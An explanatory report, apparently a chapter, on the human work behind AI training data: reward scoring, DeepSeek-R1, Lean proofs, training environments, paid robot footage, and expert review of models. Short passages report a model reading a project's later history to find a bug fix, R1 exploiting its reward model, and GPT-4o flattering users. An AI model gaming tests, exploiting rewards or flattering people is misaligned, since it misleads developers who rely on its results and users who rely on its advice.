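The model writes 16 programs. Software runs them all on the tests and gives each program 1 if it passes everything and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four pass, while most of the others add 21 to the day and produce dates like 41 December. As with rubric scores, GRPO takes each program's distance from the average (0.25) and divides it by the spread (a standard deviation of 0.43). The result sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt, including any reasoning the model wrote before the code:

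| Programs that pass | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore changes the model much more than a common one.

The model learns whatever passes the tests, which may not be what the developer wanted. If it can see the tests, it can write a program that just lists their answers, so developers keep some tests hidden. When the task is to fix a bug in a real project, the model's copy of the project may include its later history, and Barber and Denain mention a model that looked there for the fix.

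### What DeepSeek-R1 did without demonstrations

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called o1 on problems with checkable answers but published little about how. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations or preference comparisons. Software checked its mathematics answers against known ones, ran its programs on tests, and gave a further reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

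R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. During training it began to write longer reasoning, check its own steps and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this. It produced about 5.3 million answers over the training run, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. If people had checked them at ten minutes per answer and $25 an hour, the checking would have cost about $22 million.

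R1-Zero still depended heavily on human work. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues say this allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that text also contained answers from OpenAI's models. A mathematics question was useful only if somebody had already worked out the answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of that reasoning in a more natural style. A model then rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek later added about 600,000 reasoning examples whose answers a check or a model had marked correct, and 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation.

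| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| General chat, corrected for length (AlpacaEval) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages barely improved R1's mathematics but made it a much better chatbot. Human work doesn't explain all of that improvement, because those stages also included more reinforcement learning and 66,000 comparisons judged by a model. Still, DeepSeek found no reliable automatic check for tasks like writing, so it used human annotation to create examples for them. It also limited reinforcement learning on these tasks to a few hundred steps, because with more training the model started to exploit the reward model.

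### Proofs that a computer checks

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't easily tell whether they were right. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked around this with temporary help from mathematicians, who graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. A second model learned to predict the grades. It could correctly predict a low grade but invent the faults it cited, so the mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and a third model learned to grade them too.

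Grading took people longer as the proofs got harder and the errors subtler. DeepSeek replaced all the human graders with models for the last two rounds of training. It ran the checking model many times on each proof, had a model confirm any reported faults, and used the outcome as the grade. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Experts marked its answers, but they had graded training data for only a few rounds.

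Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs without human graders. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. This check doesn't require a known answer, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved. Researchers already use the results of Lean's checks in training, for example in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026).

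Models can now produce such proofs on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, calls the theorem the last of 100 on a famous list of challenges. A month later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results from an internal model, with Lean code for 290 of the results.

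People still have to make sure that Lean is checking the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, though the error is easy to miss, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A different slip might make a statement true but trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results, the code proved something other than the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said otherwise.

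Someone who knows Lean can spot the mistake about zero in moments, but other statements take much longer to read. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge result in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. The author also thought the successful proof was the best evidence that the definitions were right, so a person's reading may add only a little. Checking statements is skilled work, but it needs few people compared with checking proofs.

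### Who builds the environments?

Mathematics problems often need nothing but a question and a way to check the answer, but office work needs a full training environment. Barber and Denain's interviews and the SemiAnalysis figure for websites give these prices:

| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
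| One task | $200–2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |

One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 website has 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks cost ten times as much as the website. The tasks, which are the part specialists work on, also stop being useful sooner, so they account for most of the continuing expense.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for tasks because they spend so much on computing for each one. Barber and Denain quote its estimate of $2,400. The estimate assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run, over five runs. Mechanize took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues say they used 16 for each question. With 16, the total would be $600, less than many tasks already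 cost. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in the higher figure.

Many kinds of company now compete to build environments. Bespoke Labs, a start-up that does this, raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Data vendors sell environments too, and Mercor bought Deeptune partly to do so. Contracts are often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter. But one founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers were doing substantially more of the work themselves, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their plans secret. Software companies may also help, since a company such as Slack knows the quirks of its own product best.

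### Can models build their own tasks?

DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that keep their tests private. It had a model write programs that generated test cases, then checked those tests against old competition entries. It threw out any test that rejected an entry known to be correct, and from the rest it picked tests that caught mistakes in incorrect entries. DeepSeek didn't have to pay people to write tests, but the method would have been much weaker without solutions that programmers had written for fun or for practice.

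Software can also generate puzzles, such as ciphers and logic grids, together with their answers. For bug fixing, DeepSeek used real bugs from public GitHub projects, where programmers had described each one and written tests for their own use.

Office environments are harder. A researcher at one developer complained to Barber and Denain that "everyone" was using AI to write copies of websites, and that many were too buggy to be useful. That was around January 2026, and a model that can write 13 million lines of working Lean can probably build a decent booking site, so building the software will likely take fewer people each year. Models may have more trouble learning what a bookkeeper does when two invoices have the same number, because bookkeepers rarely write that down. People who create tasks told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field mattered more than skill in machine learning.

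### How much professional work can software check?

It is common to say that programmers can check their work automatically but most other professionals can't. This is true of most whole jobs and false of many of the tasks within them:

| Work | Software can check | Software can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | It passes its tests | Other programmers will be able to maintain it |
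| Filing a tenant's claim | The amount, county and dates are right | The covering letter is persuasive |
| Keeping accounts | The totals match the bank statement | An unusual expense was reasonable |
| Updating customer records | The right fields changed and no others | The customer needed a phone call instead |

The middle column covers a lot of paid work. Barber and Denain found that office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records were among the fastest-growing kinds of environment, because they are valuable and easy to score. The first row also shows that tests don't fully measure quality even in programming, since many programs can pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others.

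Some professions do have a check that AI could learn from, but it is slow or unreliable. A bank may wait five years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A patient may get worse after the right treatment or recover after the wrong one. Simulations give an answer at once, but somebody has to decide how the simulated borrowers and patients behave.

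Developers can also turn professional knowledge into multiple-choice questions, as DeepSeek did for 22,000 questions in science and medicine. The automatic check then grades only the chosen letter. With four options, a model that guesses at random still gets a reward a quarter of the time, and training reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the correct guess.

Software can check the amount and date in a tenant's claim, but only after an expert has worked out the correct ones for each new case. Automatic checks therefore save people much more time on judging answers than on inventing tasks.

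### Learning from users and workplaces

Some useful data comes from things people do anyway. When a programmer accepts an AI system's suggestion and later deletes half of it, she has judged it more carefully than many paid raters would, because she needs the code to work. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can use data from its users to build training tasks.

Ordinary users also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery. Users can tell whether they like an answer about their deposit, but most won't find out whether it was correct until they get to court, and few will come back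 to rate it.

Privacy also limits the supply. DeepSeek took some of R1's prompts from users who had explicitly agreed to share their data. OpenAI and Anthropic let consumers keep their chats out of training, and by default they don't train on data from business customers. This default excludes much of the most useful material, such as the hardest questions a law firm asks through its business account.

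An employer could instead record its staff's screens, clicks and keystrokes, which would provide demonstrations of real work at almost no extra cost. The recordings would also capture passwords, messages to spouses and clients' secrets. European data-protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to such recording, since refusing may have consequences. Recordings also leave out the reasons for what people do. They show an accountant changing a figure but not the phone call that prompted the change, and the obvious way to learn the reason is to pay her to explain it.

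Old company records have the same gaps, but they show how emails, contracts and spreadsheets fit together in a real business, which is hard to invent. In 2003 a US regulator published about half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and researchers have used them ever since. A developer could buy similar archives from failing companies, but those companies may not be free to sell everything they hold. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, for trying to sell customer information that it had promised never to share. Company records also include plenty of bad work, such as Enron's misleading accounts, so someone has to decide which records a model should imitate.

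Training on a better model's answers is often the cheapest substitute for hiring a specialist. DeepSeek used output from its R1 model to train several smaller models from other developers, which then reasoned better than the original versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but such a ban is hard to enforce once the answers have spread across the web. This kind of training also does little for developers that already have the best models, and those developers are the biggest customers of the vendors that supply specialists.

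### What the free text would cost

Existing text is by far the largest source of data that developers don't commission. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150.

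Even at those rates, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Their estimate is 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is well above their range. That model's pretraining text had 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Writing that many words would take about 6 billion hours and cost $24 billion. Mercor's experts, working 2.5 million hours a quarter, would need about 600 years to write them.

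The wage and the typing speed are deliberately set far too low. The same method would put the cost of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. However, the method also treats every word of spam and repetition on the web as worth paying for, and a developer paying by the word would buy far fewer. The estimate is a better measure of the human effort that went into the text than of what anyone would pay for it.

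Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should pay the writers. They also give the opposing view, that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that an engineer who learns a trick from a blog doesn't owe the blogger part of her next pay rise. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, about $3,000 each, or twenty times Kandpal and Raffel's price for a novel. Payments like these go to authors and publishers for existing books, so even a general duty to pay for training text would create little new work for data workers.

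## Will robots need a new mass of paid demonstrators?

Developers of language models started with trillions of words that people had already written, but robot developers have no comparable record of movement and touch. People rarely have a reason to write down how hard they grip a wet glass. According to IBM Think's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the largest robotics research datasets held only a few tens of hours around 2023, until a project called Open X pooled about 2,000. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) estimated that reading a language model's training text would take a person 100 million hours, over 1,000 times the length of the largest robot dataset.

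The web has plenty of video of people using their hands, but a film of someone cracking an egg doesn't show how hard they press, and their fingers often hide the point of contact. Robot developers therefore pay people to make recordings.

### Three ways to record a chore

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's arms remotely while the robot records what its cameras see and how each joint moves. This gives the model examples of movements the robot's motors can make. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of even a cheap station at about $20,000. Spread over 2,000 hours of use, that is $10 an hour, and an operator adds about $25 to $50 an hour. The robot also needs repairs and tends to stay in the same few rooms.

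The second method is to have people wear cameras while they do ordinary chores. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, describes a head-mounted recorder whose parts cost under $200. Software estimates the positions of the wrists and fingers in each frame and converts them into movements for a robot hand. The estimates contain errors, and the video doesn't record force.

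People can also do the chore with a handheld gripper like the one on the robot. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) tracked such grippers with an external camera system and measured how far they were open, both to within a millimetre. The robot can copy these movements more directly, but it can't learn anything that needs five fingers. Companies rarely publish the cost per hour, but labour probably costs about the same as for worn cameras, and the equipment is much cheaper than a robot.

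Labelling the recordings takes comparatively little human work. The phone and electronics company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers, and a model described them all in about two weeks, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Watching them at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would have taken one person 50 years. But Xiaomi still used people to divide up and describe another 1,000 hours, and recorded more than 7,200 hours on its own robots to adapt its robot-control model to them.

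### The market in 2026

Maxinsights, a Californian start-up, sells footage from wearable cameras. It has more than 5,000 contractors in six countries who film themselves loading dishwashers, making smoothies or washing cars. Dina (2026), in *Maxinsights*, reports that the company has recorded over 2 million hours, of which 1.5 million are ready for training.

In TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights"), the company's founder, Yuguang Yuan, says that it took in about $1 million in 2025 and forecasts annual recurring revenue of about $250 million for 2026. This growth is uncertain, because the second figure is a forecast, and it is a run rate rather than a full year's revenue. It is also doubtful that all of the $250 million would recur, because only eight of the company's 30-odd customers have recurring contracts. Those eight would have to pay an average of about $31 million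 a year each to make up the whole amount.

Yuan's figures suggest a rough price of $50 per hour of footage. Maxinsights had recorded about 20,000 hours by the end of 2025, or $50 of revenue per hour. It produced 450,000 hours in its best month so far, which would be about $46 per hour at a run rate of $250 million. Each customer may pay less, since the company could sell the same footage to several. If $50 is about right, an hour of finished footage costs a developer roughly as much as an hour of teleoperation, but a million hours of footage are far easier to buy than a million hours of teleoperation.

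Three months like that best one would add up to 1.35 million recorded hours of human time, more than half of the 2.5 million expert hours that Foody reports for Mercor in a quarter.

Delivery companies have entered the market with their existing workforces. In March 2026 DoorDash launched Tasks, an app that pays couriers to film themselves washing dishes or folding clothes. Uber and Instacart have made similar moves, according to Claims Journal's *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (2026). If one in eight of DoorDash's 8 million US couriers recorded for two hours, the company would have as much footage as Maxinsights.

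In China, much of the data collection has involved robots. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, used 100 of them to record nearly 3,000 hours for a public dataset. In India, start-ups such as Humyn AI and FPV Labs are recruiting people to wear cameras. Investors are backing companies that focus on factory work, such as Microagi, which raised $55 million in July (SiliconANGLE, *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work*, 2026).

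Terms for the people who record the footage are poorly documented. DoorDash shows the pay before a courier accepts a task and bases it on effort and complexity, so the hourly rate depends on how fast the courier works. Workers have little power to ask for more pay because nearly everyone can do tasks like folding a shirt. DoorDash uses the footage to evaluate its own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology.

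Privacy is a bigger problem here than in most data work, because the recordings show the inside of people's homes. An earlier Maxinsights headset had six cameras covering 270 degrees, partly to keep the wearer's hands always in view. Cameras covering that much of a room will also film children, visitors and the post on the kitchen table. The company also records in restaurants and hotels, where a contractor can't consent on behalf of the guests.

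### What another hour of footage buys

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained robot models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person footage. They then gave each model the same small set of teleoperated examples, usually 100 per task, and tested it on five jobs, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. With more footage, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, where 1 means finishing the whole job. Partial success earns some credit, so a robot that only picks up the syringe gets 0.1.

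Dyna Robotics, whose main footage supplier is Maxinsights by the latter's account, has tested a much wider range. Its model DYNA-2 learned from up to a million hours of human video before any training on robots. Average scores on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53%, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase in footage. The last three rows below simply continue that trend, using the $50 price and 2,000 hours of recording per person per year:

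| Hours of footage | Average score | Cost | People recording for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | $50,000 | Less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | $500,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 45% | $5 million | 50 |
| 1 million | 53% | $50 million | 500 |
| 10 million | 64% (projected) | $500 million | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 75% (projected) | $5 billion | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 86% (projected) | $50 billion | 500,000 |

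Dyna Robotics (2026) says it is aiming for 10 million hours of data. Recording that much in a year would take about as many people as Maxinsights already has. A mass of demonstrators would exist only if someone paid for the amounts in the last two rows of the table, and $50 billion is a lot to spend on training a robot that still fails often.

The projection is crude because it extends four results that Dyna produced and scored itself, and because averages hide sudden jumps. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, DYNA-2 scored zero at 100,000 hours and 90% at a million. Developers can also improve a robot by giving it more practice on the particular job. Still, each extra point takes more footage than the last, so developers have a strong reason to look for alternatives.

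*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a more tightly controlled experiment, found smaller gains. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human footage from about 18 hours to 1,850. The success rate of one type of model in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, which is only 13 more successes in 240 attempts and could be luck. A second type improved by a similar amount, so there was probably a small benefit. Predictions of where the wrist should go got steadily better, but predictions of finger movements did not.

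Models trained on footage also learn more about hands than about the objects the hands touch. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained models to predict what a video would show next, given the person's movements. In a video of someone folding a sheet of paper, their best model placed the hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper wrong throughout. Adding more footage improved the predictions of objects only slowly.

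They also found a cheap substitute for much of the footage. A model trained on 1,000 hours of footage predicted hands better than one trained on 30,000 hours when it received the movements as a drawing of the arms and hands as well as in numbers, and the other model had no drawing.

### What could replace the recordings

Some of the footage is already free. Ma and colleagues compared 5,000 hours of first-person video from HumanNet, a million-hour collection gathered from the web, with 5,000 hours of teleoperation. After the same further training on robots, the model trained on web video succeeded 52.5% more often on familiar tasks and 90% more often on unfamiliar ones than the model trained on teleoperation. More than 800,000 hours of HumanNet are first-person, although Yuan told Forbes that there is "no archive of people loading dishwashers from a first-person view". Paid footage has to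 be better than what is free, for example by keeping the hands in view or covering jobs that people don't post online.

Simulation is cheaper still, and robots already learn to walk largely in simulated worlds. Handling objects is harder to simulate because small errors in contact or friction change what happens next. topicqueue describes a comparison of three physics simulators with real measurements. None was accurate on every kind of task, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects, which makes tasks like laundry hard to simulate.

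Developers also train models to act as simulators, but these models need data too. *DreamDojo* trained its simulator on 44,000 hours of video of people. The robot maker 1X has had good results training its simulator on recordings of robots working autonomously, which would reduce the need for video of people.

Once a model has trained on enough data, it may need very few demonstrations to learn a new task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% average success on ten simple tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after training on five minutes of examples per task. Some of the demonstrations can come from a simulator. This supports the idea that large-scale collection is needed only once, though the company hasn't stopped collecting. It declared robotics "no longer limited by data" when it had 270,000 hours, and its next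 model used half a million hours.

The most serious long-term competitor is probably data from robots that customers are already paying for. Dyna's robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 2 million hours, as much as Maxinsights has collected in total. People would still have to take over when a robot got stuck, an arrangement that Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* compares to a safety driver in a self-driving car. If they did so 2% of the time, the robots would need 40,000 hours of human control a year, or about 20 full-time operators. But robots can only gather data this way on jobs they already do well enough for customers to pay.

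### Is this crowd work again?

DoorDash's tasks are general crowd work, almost the same as those on Mechanical Turk, while Maxinsights is closer to an outsourcing firm. Local staffing agencies hire its contractors, but Maxinsights manages them directly because, Yuan says, that produces better data than a loose network of people earning extra money.

The amount of work per person varies widely. Maxinsights has recorded about 400 hours for each of its current contractors, while the 30,000 hours that Dong and colleagues used came from 14,019 people, or about two hours each.

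Developers have a good reason to prefer many people for a few hours each, because a model learns more from a new kitchen than from another day in the same one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, models that learned from a single source of human footage made prediction errors at least 2.8 times as large as models that learned from a similar amount of mixed footage. Part of that gap came from differences in the robot data, but variety almost certainly helped. This favours platforms like DoorDash, but it also means each courier may get only a few hours of work before the company has enough footage of their kitchen.

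General crowd work has therefore found a new market, but recording ordinary chores looks more like a large one-time project than a permanent occupation. It may well take several rounds. Mike Xia, who runs the robot company Anvil Robotics, says the industry is in "try everything mode" about which kinds of data it needs (Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*). Maxinsights is developing a glove that measures grip force. If force data turns out to be essential, 2 million hours of video can't supply it, and people will have to record chores such as loading the dishwasher again while wearing the gloves.

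Repeat orders would be the clearest sign that the work will last, particularly if developers keep buying footage of people washing dishes when their robots already wash dishes for customers. If they buy only new sensor readings or recordings of unfamiliar jobs, the work will continue in bursts and shift towards people with unusual manual skills. Dyna's next test should also help, because few developers will pay for 100 million hours if 10 million brings much less than another 11 points.

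## What is left for people to judge when models outdo the experts?

Almost anyone can tell whether a robot has loaded a dishwasher properly. But in fields such as physics, a model may now be more reliable than the specialist a developer hires to check it. When it is, the specialist's corrections can do harm.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently:

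| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Model wrong | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The model and the expert disagree on 14% of the questions, and the expert is wrong in 68% of those disagreements (9.5 ÷ 14). A developer who always used the expert's answer instead of the model's would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

Her answers are also a poor test of the model. The model agrees with her on 86% of the questions (both are right on 85.5% and both are wrong on 0.5%), so it looks less accurate than she is. Even a perfect model would score only 90%, because 10% of her answers are wrong. If the developer improved the model's accuracy from 95% to 99%, its score would rise only from 86% to about 89%.

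Hiring more experts makes their combined judgment more accurate. If two such experts independently give the same answer and the model gives the other, there is an 81% chance that the experts are right. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, which is more often than the model, but three experts cost three times as much as one. Once the model reaches 99%, it takes five experts to match it. Real experts do worse than these figures because they learned from the same textbooks and share some mistakes.

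### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically do one in about a day. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at about $2.33 each.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right. Most of the problems apply known methods to new cases, so this isn't evidence that Astra can do highly original physics. But many of the specialists had adapted problems from their own recent papers.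 If people make mistakes on material they know that well, a physicist whom a data vendor hires by the hour will make them too.

The same thing happens with easier questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models and examined 69 where the models' shared answer differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong in 63 cases, and the models' answer was right in 61.

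Test makers can make this problem much worse by selecting questions that models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, asked experts for questions at the limit of human knowledge, and sent a question on to reviewers only if leading models failed it. This rule keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with a wrong official answer, since a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, and 5% of them have a wrong answer that no model gives:

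| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6,650 | 500 | 7% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

The experts are equally careful in all three rows, but as models improve, the rule picks out more of their mistakes and fewer hard questions. Data vendors face the same problem when they tell specialists to keep rewriting a task until the developer's model fails. Paying a second specialist to do the task without seeing the answer therefore becomes more important every year.

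Humanity's Last Exam turned out to have many errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse found chemistry and biology answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published literature. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The test's makers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

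Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba then checked the whole test for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts reviewed each question, while several models attempted it eight times. Of 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and 1,143 were corrected. The other 689 remain uncertain. Some repairs may have changed only the worked explanation, so the 1,143 original answers were not necessarily all wrong. But models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been at fault. If scores on the other questions barely moved, about a quarter of the questions had that kind of fault.

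In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, physicists at Yale and elsewhere, traced each apparent mistake on six physics tests to the model, the marking software or the question. On the three tests that drew on existing exercises, only 4 of 152 apparent mistakes were the model's. In one case, the software marked a rope tension of P/(3√6) wrong because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same value.

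The audit raised the model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%, but nearly all of the increase came from dropping questions. The auditors cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, so the two scores amount to about 96 and 91 correct answers. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of materials, is better evidence that the model had been getting credit for far too few answers. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and the model's score still rose from 61% to 87.2%.

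These audits took a lot of skilled human work. The Yale study had dozens of professors and graduate researchers but still lacked the people to check 14 of the 70 problems in CritPt, the most advanced of the six tests. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have since worked with researchers to produce HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reduced the checking by having experts look only at questions that one model had failed on every attempt. This method misses any question on which the model gave the same wrong answer as the official key.

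People are still more reliable at some tasks that need no qualifications. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 easy problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but when given groups of four similar problems, they solved all four only 85.8% of the time on average. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved seeing something in a picture.

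If a careful person is right 99% of the time on an easier task and the model 97%, the person is right in about three-quarters of the cases where they disagree. So an ordinary worker can still correct a model on these tasks when an expert can no longer correct it on harder ones. But the developer needs few of these corrections, because the person and the model disagree on only about 4% of the problems.

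### Judging with an AI's help

Experts who can't outdo a model alone may still be able to check its work if another model points out possible faults. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid people to insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe the bugs, then trained a model called CriticGPT on the results. Reviewers with CriticGPT's comments did better than reviewers without them about 60% of the time. CriticGPT alone found more bugs than paid reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

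Another method gives the judge two opposing arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but they could see short quotations that software had checked against it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Wen and colleagues found that a single persuasive model could mislead people on the same kind of question, so it probably matters a great deal to have an opponent whose task is to expose bad evidence.

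Other experiments are less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered performance. In a trial of 50 doctors published in 2024, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

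The example of the 95% model and the 90% expert shows why this happens. Suppose she reviews every disagreement after reading the model's reasons. The model is right in 68% of the disagreements, so her review improves accuracy only if she picks the right side more often than that. If she picks the right side 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 96.7%. If she does so 60% of the time, it falls to 93.9%, below the 95% the developer would get without paying her.

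A reviewer is more likely to reach 80% when she can check the disputed point directly. A programmer can run the code and see the bug, and a physicist can find the wrong sign in her own calculation after Astra's answer prompts her to look. A doctor usually can't check a diagnosis this directly. Developers should therefore test whether reviewers improve a model's answers on each kind of task, rather than rely on the reviewers' qualifications.

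### Questions without an answer key

Everything so far concerns questions with answers that don't depend on who is judging. For other questions, particular people's wishes or decisions are the standard, and a model can't be right when it contradicts them. A single conversation with the tenant who wants her deposit back could raise both kinds:

| Question | Who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the landlord miss the 21-day deadline? | Anyone who applies the law to the dates correctly, including a model |
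| Does she want a friendly letter or a threatening one? | The tenant |
| The charity running the chatbot forbids advice on "cases in court". Does that cover a claim she filed yesterday? | The charity |
| Should a landlord be allowed to reject tenants on a model's advice alone? | Legislators and courts |

People can still be mistaken about these questions. The tenant may want a threatening letter because she believes it will get her money back sooner, and a model might correctly predict that it won't. Once she has seen that prediction, the choice is hers. The charity's manager may have forgotten about claims like this one when she wrote the rule, but she is the one who can say what the charity wants.

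Writing exam questions involves both kinds of judgment. A physicist knows best what she meant to ask, but she has no special authority over the answer, as Astra's results showed. If she leaves out an assumption, the question may have no definite answer until she or another expert supplies that assumption.

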